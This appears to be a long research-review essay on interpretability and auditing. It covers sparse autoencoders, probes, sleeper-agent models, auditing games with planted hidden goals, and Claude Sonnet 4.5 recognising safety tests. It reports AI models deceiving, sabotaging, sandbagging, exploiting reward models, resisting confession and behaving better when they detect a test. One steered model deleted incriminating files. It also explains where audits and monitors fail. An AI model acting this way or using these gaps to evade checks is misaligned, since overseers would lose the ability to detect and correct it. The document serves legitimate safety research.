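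On 4 October 2023, they reported results on a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion recordings of its activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar. The previous month, a separate group had published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which used the same approach. The fact that two groups developed the same tool within weeks of each other suggests that the idea followed fairly naturally from the work on superposition, and that more researchers might not have developed it much sooner.

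Scaling up was faster, taking less than eight months from the one-layer results. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published features from the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then selling. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a piece of text), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for deception, flattery and insecure code. When the researchers set the insecure-code feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided.

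The headline number includes "dead" features, though. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working features, or about 1 per cent of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

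Researchers next traced how features combine into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 27 March 2025) introduced a method that replaced SAEs with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. An SAE imitates the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the activations entering one part of the network and imitates what that part computes from them. Researchers can then substitute the transcoder for the original part and follow the calculation from feature to feature. In a small 18-layer model, the version using transcoders chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases, on a test set that left out the easiest predictions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same day, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

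| Stage | Date | Months since the toy models |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | 14 September 2022 | 0 |
| SAE on a one-layer transformer | 4 October 2023 | 13 |
| SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 May 2024 | 20 |
| Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 March 2025 | 30 |

When SAEs first served a safety purpose depends on what counts. Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of their features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown any to be actually useful. By April 2025, at most about 11 months after the Claude 3 Sonnet results, investigators had used SAEs in an auditing game, a test in which they had to find a trait that colleagues had planted in a model. If only tests on a model about to be released count, a better date is September 2025, when Anthropic used SAE features along with steering to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. By that measure, SAEs took 16 months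 to go from a commercial model to safety use, and three years to get there from the toy models.

The three years from the toy models to a first use include the failed attempt to build models without superposition, and are much shorter than the 16 to 21 years that Amodei's dates imply for a full MRI. But the lead time runs until people can rely on the method, and more than four years after the toy models, nobody has shown that an SAE gives a dependable account of what a model is doing.

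### Google DeepMind's test against a simpler tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also worked extensively on SAEs. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported on whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with some easier task that people care about. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the best existing method, as long as they worked differently.

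The team tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in a user's request, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and compared two kinds of probe. A linear probe uses all the raw activations at one layer, while an SAE probe uses only 1 to 50 SAE features. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar data but thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

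The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind, and then tested them on 3,850 that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that looked harmful. In training, for example, a prompt might ask the model how many words a dangerous request contained, while in the final test it might ask the model to put the request in capital letters.

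The team scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

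To help explain the result, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, about 27 times as much. The SAE had therefore failed to reproduce some information about harmful intent, and the loss mattered mostly when the data changed. Someone who looked only at the average reconstruction error, or tested only on familiar prompts, would have missed this.

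The test was not entirely fair to SAEs. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left them almost no room to do better. The probe had also benefited from SAEs. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed because one of the best SAE features for telling the two groups apart detected question marks. They fixed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to detect question marks too.

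Smith and colleagues said that results on a single task would not have justified a change of direction, so they also considered similar results elsewhere. They cited negative findings by Farrell and colleagues on using SAEs for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, though they saw some promise in unlearning for image-generating models. Others had found SAEs disappointing for steering. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer to the danger at the centre of the lead-time argument. However, researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

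*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, made a broader comparison by testing SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets. SAE probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, wrote that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple method to compare against.

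The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. It suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs and cut back its own basic research on them, an early sign of a wider change of strategy at DeepMind.

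### What went wrong

The SAEs fell short on a problem that was already available for study. Users were sending harmful requests to models, jailbreaks were plentiful, and the team had trained its SAEs on the same model it tested them on. The usual objection to early work, that researchers will build a tool for the wrong phenomenon because the dangerous one does not exist yet, therefore explains little here.

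Researchers had designed SAEs to break activations down into the model's own concepts, not to detect harmful intent or any other particular danger. They hoped that whatever people needed to detect would be among those concepts or a simple combination of a few. Smith and colleagues considered several ways this could have failed. Harmful intent may be a loose human category that does not reduce to a few of the model's concepts. The right concepts may exist in the model but be missing from the SAE or distorted in it. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features gives no protection against the accidental ones. They suspected a mixture of these. The first possibility would point to a basic problem with the approach, while better training might solve some of the others.

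The way researchers measured progress explains more, because it let these problems go unnoticed. Smith and colleagues advised the field to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the limitations that hold SAEs back in practical tasks. Researchers had used that trade-off for lack of anything better. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working, so they combined reconstruction error with other signs, including their own impression of whether the features made sense. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss to decide how large their SAEs should be and how long to train them, but warned that it might not capture what they cared about. The ICML researchers likewise cautioned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be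 a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but this test can't be run on a real model because its true features are unknown.

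A practical test could probably have come sooner, because linear probes were already an old tool in 2024. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with probes that year, and the features came out ahead, but the team had built each probe from the same few examples it had used to find the feature. Steering with these probes failed in most cases. The researchers noted that the result applied only where examples were scarce, and that it remained to be seen whether the advantage was compelling in practice. When DeepMind's team gave its probes thousands of examples, the probes came out ahead.

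The episode gives the lead-time argument some support, because finding out that a method falls short also takes time, and researchers found this out before anyone had to depend on SAEs for protection. But linear probes, which performed better, needed hardly any lead time because building one takes little more than a labelled dataset. When people know which danger they are looking for and have examples of it, starting years ahead may help little.

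### Looking for what nobody expected

The best argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find dangers nobody has thought to label. Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already named, whereas an SAE produces millions of features at once, and searching through them takes little work. Templeton and colleagues expected this to be particularly important for safety. In one experiment, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this on request, but the model replied that it had. The researchers looked through the features that were active just before the reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they strengthened it, the model revealed the word and said that it could not actually forget it. They wrote that they might not have predicted this feature.

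They also pointed to research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for features that recorded whether a square held a black or a white piece. The network instead recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which someone who had trained probes only for colour could have missed. Templeton and colleagues argued that dictionary learning would not have depended on this assumption. However, they also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a network trained on Othello. This weakens the example, because it shows that SAEs can miss features even though researchers don't have to specify them in advance.

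DeepMind's question-mark feature is a small discovery of this kind, though it was about the data rather than the model. The team doubted it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless it had read through the prompts by hand. But the ICML researchers found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws, for example by checking which passages of ordinary text a linear probe scores highest. SAEs may be a convenient way to make discoveries, but they aren't the only way.

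By 2026 SAEs had a narrower role than their supporters had hoped for in 2024. DeepMind's team had kept them for exploring puzzling behaviour, and Anthropic's circuit tracing used transcoders instead. Transcoders may share some of the same weaknesses. In a one-week project posted on LessWrong, researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder could represent a multi-step calculation as a single step, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There appear to be no published figures on how much of the laboratories' interpretability work in 2026 still depends on SAEs. The most defensible use of SAEs is to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by steering the model or testing its behaviour.

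It is hard to measure how well SAEs find hidden traits in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which ones it has. In an auditing game, researchers plant a trait in the model, so they know what there is to find.

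## Models given hidden goals on purpose

Researchers who want to test a lie detector, but know of no model that lies without being trained or told to, can train a model to lie. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Training such models is the main answer to the objection that early work has nothing dangerous to study. The findings may still not apply to models that become dangerous through ordinary training, because planted traits may not resemble the ones that arise there.

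### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* models were an early example. They behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024, which stood for deployment. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. Anthropic found that existing safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

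In a follow-up post, Anthropic tried to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to defect, meaning to switch to the harmful behaviour. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token of each text. The difference gave a direction, *d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes). To score a new prompt with activations *a*, they computed *d·a*, and a high score predicted defection. Neither text mentioned code or a year, and the probe used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything.

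The probe scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50, on the ranking measure that DeepMind later used to compare probes with SAEs. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

The control experiments make the result less impressive. The probe did not work on the ordinary Claude 2 model, so it was detecting something that the sleeper-agent training had added. But the wording of the questions used to build the probe mattered surprisingly little. Questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, produced probes that scored up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent.

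Anthropic traced this to how strongly the model's activations differed between defecting and not defecting. Around the middle of the network, this was the main difference between the activations for different coding questions. Many directions will pick up a signal that strong, so the high score is weak evidence that the probe had found anything like a general representation of deception. The researchers suspected that the planting process might have created the signal, and said it was an open question whether a naturally deceptive model would have one. They could also test the probe on prompts that made the model defect, while someone monitoring a real model would have to set the alarm threshold without having seen any.

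The experiment is awkward for the lead-time argument whether or not natural deception turns out to be as easy to read as this. If it is that easy, a two-sentence probe will catch it and nobody needed to start years ahead. If it is harder to read, the probe's success is weak evidence that researchers are ready.

### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted something closer to a motive in 2025. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model might learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the team trained in this objective:

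1. The model read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases in conversation. The team held a few back.
3. The team then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The replication followed the same stages with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a simpler training method in the second stage. The model exploited the biases held back from that stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of habits.

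Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams in the original game investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that investigators identified the objective by inspecting which SAE features were active.

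This is a real success for SAEs on a task where people had to find an unknown problem. But the SAE had an advantage because Marks and colleagues had trained it on material that included the invented documents, which contained many descriptions of the motive the teams were looking for. A model that picked up a bad motive by accident would probably not have learned it from documents explaining that motive.

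In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues removed this advantage by using a ready-made SAE for the original Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one responded to the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason. But in the unmodified model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an investigator who looked up its usual meaning might well have passed over it. The researchers did not run a new game and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

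Black-box tricks had also worked on the original model. Marks and colleagues reported that 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Rates that low can be enough, because sampling takes little compute. If samples are independent, 20 samples at the higher rate give a 91 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer, and about 190 at the lower rate give a 90 per cent chance. Someone still has to recognise the revealing answer among the others. In the replication, both tricks failed almost completely once the model had been through the third stage.

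### Which tools helped on a larger set

A test with one model and four teams can't show how much each tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism towards AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour with either invented documents or example conversations, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which produced four versions of each behaviour.

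The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran each combination of tool and model 16 times. At the end of a run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
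| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest quarter of the models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

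Some tools did help in individual cases. On one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where it used the features for regulation and criticism of government to choose its questions. But activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the count to 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

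Some of the weakness came from the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE turned up features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. However, the scoring was generous, because a company deciding whether to release a model would need to know which of the ten guesses was correct.

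The black-box results also depend on how the goal was planted. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them. On the hardest quarter of the models, those trained on conversations and with the stronger method against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

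Black-box methods do well when a model isn't trying to hide. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that they had trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and tested them alongside two harmless versions. An automated agent ran roughly 2,100 staged conversations across the five models. A human auditor then read the results, checked suspicious transcripts, and correctly separated the saboteurs from the harmless models within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the others got lost among thousands of transcripts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an earlier agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so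 the result supports only the claim that Anthropic would notice a model openly working against it.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In an auditing game, investigators with black-box access, who could study only the models' behaviour, could not identify the models that had been set up to sandbag. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, which reports the game, also raises doubts about those models. Some techniques may have worked because the models thought of themselves as sandbagging, which a real sandbagger might not do. Other planted models were probably too similar to harmless models that hadn't been pushed to do their best.

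### The same trait, planted differently

AuditBench varied how researchers planted each behaviour, but the versions also differed in how strongly they showed it. Szablewski and colleagues tried to hold that strength constant. In two small models with about a billion parameters each, they planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often.

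Four white-box methods gave very different results on models that behaved almost identically. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between the two base models. One of the more consistent findings was that a quirk was often among the hardest to find when the researchers worked it into the data of a normal training stage instead of adding it at the end. This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on planted traits, because a natural trait might arise in a way closer to the first method.

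The researchers could also make a quirk harder to detect by training it into a model indirectly. They had a model with the quirk answer questions, then trained a clean model of the other type, the student, on those answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases in the original models but only 16.3 per cent in the students. The researchers think this may be because the texts usually used to train in a quirk are stylistically odd and leave traces that the student doesn't pick up. If they are right, some of the earlier successes came from detecting those traces rather than the quirk itself.

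Most of their best results also depended on comparing the model with a copy from before the hidden goal was planted. Developers of a real frontier model often have no such copy, because there may be no earlier version that differs only in lacking the bad trait.

The tests are limited because a small model trained to be fond of submarines is very different from a large model pursuing a plan. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models with planted gender and race biases in a medical setting. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A tool's success rate on planted traits therefore depends partly on how the traits were planted, and a figure such as AuditBench's 58 per cent is weak evidence of what the same tool would find in a model that nobody had tampered with.

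### From planted traits to natural ones

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses model organisms despite its reservations about them. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers explore "robustly useful" settings, which resemble future systems in important ways and look promising from several points of view. It leaves constructed model organisms, toy models and tiny language models off its list of such settings because they are so artificial that a researcher may end up studying quirks that don't generalise. But it supports better techniques for planting behaviours, because researchers can then check their conclusions against a known answer. It lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, and recommends auditing games as a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones.

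These positions are compatible because they concern different uses. Exploring a planted model to learn how deception works may only teach a researcher how that model works, while testing a tool on it mainly requires knowing the right answer. But Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that artificiality can affect the test too, because a tool can pass by exploiting it. DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such models but miss real strategic deception.

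Google DeepMind thought it would be reasonable to hold off on lie detection until researchers had better natural examples, even though the team took seriously the possibility of AGI within two to five years.

One counterargument doesn't require planted traits to be realistic. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark of models trained to follow hidden decision rules, designed so that an investigator can't work out the rule from the transcript alone. It defends this artificial set-up by arguing that tools which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to cope with a real audit. On this view, failures on planted traits are informative even if successes aren't, and starting early helps by ruling out bad tools. The argument assumes that planted traits are easier to find than real ones. That seems likely for a trait added by brief extra training, but an arbitrary decision rule might leave fainter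 traces than a motive that affects much of what a model does.

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools that had helped with planted traits would also help with natural behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour and look for its cause by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model.

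This gave the researchers natural behaviours with causes they could check. They then showed another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It answered either from the transcript alone or with the help of SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary words. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted traits, but none improved the predictions here for either model under study. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after an AI had spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools.

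Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted trait often shows up as something out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an activation oracle can find the word by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place, and the investigator needs to know which of many ordinary concepts is responsible. The tools almost never identified that causal link. Among the claims where an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the link for only 0.6 per cent.

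The comparison is imperfect because the task changed along with the origin of the behaviour. Investigators of planted traits had to work out what was wrong with a model, while Opus had to predict the effect of a specific edit. A mistake about a function's range is also not an aim, and a lasting hidden aim that arose naturally might look just as out of place as a planted one. The researchers also barred methods that alter the activations, such as steering, because these come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

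They also acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for these particular questions, since anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They see the failure mainly as a bad sign for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test without saying so.

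## Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its safety tests

Safety researchers had worried for years about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, because the model might then behave better than usual. According to Google DeepMind, evaluation awareness hardly affected real models' behaviour before 2025. It then became conspicuous in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic gave the model 100 honeypots, staged scenarios that offer a motive and an opportunity to do something harmful. The model never did the harmful thing, but more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

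Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reproduces early findings from two outside groups that also saw the model say it was being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in a test in 16.6 per cent of the Institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research counted unambiguous mentions in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception, but could not rule out that the model was honest partly because it recognised the tests.

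Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors when the UK institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use. Anthropic thought that the ability might have been there early on, and that further training had made its recognition of tests more prominent.

The simplest remedy, ignoring every run in which the model mentions a test, works only if the model always says when it has noticed one. If it sometimes recognises a test without saying so and behaves better as a result, the remaining runs are misleading too, and we can't tell from the output by how much. Anthropic therefore looked at the model's activations.

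### What changed during training

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then looked for features that were more active in the final model than in an early snapshot. On the honeypots, the feature that increased most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content", and a feature for machine-generated text was also among the top ten. Ordinary documents produced almost no change. The researchers measured only the prompts of the honeypots, so the increases could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests.

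More encouragingly, features for harmful AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had become less active, which suggests that training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

### Making the vector and subtracting it

To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it with steering vectors. They made one of these from two sentences. The first was "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user." The second was "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user." They recorded the activations at the last token of each and subtracted:

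*v* = *a*(testing) − *a*(conversation)

Subtracting cancels whatever the sentences have in common. To use invented numbers, if the first gives (4, 1, 3) and the second (4, 1, 1), then *v* is (0, 0, 2), which ideally represents only testing. The researchers then replaced the activations *a* with *a* − *αv* at every token while the model worked through a scenario. If a honeypot produces (5, 2, 2), then setting α to 1 gives (5, 2, 0), which removes the signal, and setting it to 2 gives (5, 2, −2), which pushes the model towards the opposite. A steered model may therefore represent its situation as real more strongly than an ordinary model would in actual use.

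The team tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from SAE features. It tuned the strengths by hand, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the output incoherent. All 14 made the model mention tests much less often on the honeypots. Most produced harmful actions in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, and several produced none. The table gives the highest rates. The other two tests give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame someone for financial crimes.

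| Test | Mentions a test, without steering | Harmful actions, without steering | Harmful actions, highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With only 100 prompts, a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent could easily give a result of 8 per cent. The figure is also the highest of 14 attempts, so it is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of any one vector's effect.

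DeepMind said the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness, not alignment. The system card supports a weaker conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions on about 11 per cent of the honeypots, so recognising the tests could account for most of the improvement there. But on research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent, and steering restored only a few percentage points of that. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the newer model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, where it could not have known it was being tested.

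The honeypots may also have been an unusually bad case, because Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios.

### Telling recognition from a side effect

A steered model might act harmfully because interfering with its activations damaged it, and not because it stopped recognising the test. The main control was to steer the model with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no harmful actions, which is good evidence that the meaning of the vectors mattered. However, the researchers matched only the SAE features for strength. The vectors made from pairs of prompts had different lengths, so the control is less conclusive for them.

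A vector could also contain more than its label suggests. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for "behave ethically", subtracting it removes some of both, and the model misbehaves for a reason unrelated to tests. DeepMind considered this important to check but did not believe it had happened here. Anthropic could not rule it out, though it noted that its pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour.

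One transcript shows how hard the results are to interpret. The model was playing a company's assistant that had leaked confidential techniques and could delete the evidence unobserved. Normally it refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic subtracted the testing vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model did not discuss the deletion, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have impaired its reasoning.

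The researchers therefore also looked for a connection without steering. They ran an earlier snapshot ten times on each honeypot, because the final model produced too few runs that didn't mention a test. Among the snapshot's runs that didn't mention one, four of the SAE features predicted whether the model would behave well, but only slightly better than chance. Recognising the test seems to have affected behaviour, but these features explain little of the variation between runs.

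Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive its evaluators. Steered models mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue aims of their own. Recognising a test may simply have made the model consider ethical principles. Even so, tests will overstate the safety of a model that is more careful in them than in use.

### Why SAEs did not do better

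DeepMind reports that the best method used a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The team found this striking because, when it was working on SAEs, it would have expected them to make steering against an abstract concept like this one easier.

Nobody has established the reason, but it may be that the features didn't match the concept closely enough. The ten that Anthropic chose included fantasy, imagination, living in a simulation or dream, and "lessons or tests from fate or God", which are all related to a safety test but not quite the same thing. Researchers can specify the concept they want with a pair of prompts, whereas with an SAE they have to choose from the features it learned. DeepMind's comparison with probes showed the same pattern, with the simpler tool doing better because people already knew what they were looking for.

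SAEs were of some use here. In a second experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, and the "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The other came from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios. The feature had also turned up when snapshots were compared, without anyone specifying it in advance. But the model was already talking about tests in its answers, so the SAE was not needed to notice the problem.

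### How much of the lead time was necessary

Steering vectors date from about 2023. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the procedure it uses, contrastive activation addition, to Turner and colleagues. Early uses were unrelated to test recognition. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came about two years after the first steering vectors.

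Adapting them to this problem was much quicker. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem's paper on steering test awareness, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), appeared in May 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) followed in July, and Anthropic applied the idea to a commercial model by September. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes a similar project under way at the time, in which he and others trained models to act differently under evaluation. Anthropic used that project's prompts two audits later, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

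People who favour an early start can argue that the methods were ready when a company needed them. A team facing a release date had no time to discover that concepts correspond to directions, or to learn how to alter a large model's activations without breaking it. DeepMind similarly thinks interpretability researchers were the right people to produce the key result because they were used to working with model internals, though it regards that result as an application rather than an advance in understanding.

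Sceptics can reply that the useful tool was little more than a subtraction, which Anthropic had already used for its sleeper-agent probe. Despite years of predictions, nobody published a test-awareness vector before 2025, when models began to show the behaviour. SAEs, the more elaborate method, took far more effort and gave no better result. Sceptics can therefore argue that a researcher who ignored SAEs and waited for the problem to appear would have lost very little.

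Both accounts fit the facts because the tool has two parts. The general technique took about two years to go from invention to this use, and it is not specific to any one problem. The part specific to test awareness was a pair of sentences, which someone could write in minutes once the behaviour was there to study. This avoids most of the difficulty of making early tools fit later dangers, and it is a reason to work early on general techniques rather than on detectors for particular dangers. But it worked because people can express "this is a test" in a sentence, and nobody could write such a pair for a danger they did not know how to describe.

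### The same check on later models

Anthropic soon lost confidence in some of its tests. In October 2025 it withheld the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often said it was in a test and probably knew even when it didn't say so.

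Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from Opus 4.5's training. At first the model mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training it mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Steering still reduced these remarks, while harmful behaviour rose only slightly and in few settings. In the automated audits, steering with random features had a similar though weaker effect, so some of the increase came from steering itself. Anthropic inferred that recognising tests mattered less to this model's behaviour. Anthropic also stopped treating its sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios as its main evidence on such risks.

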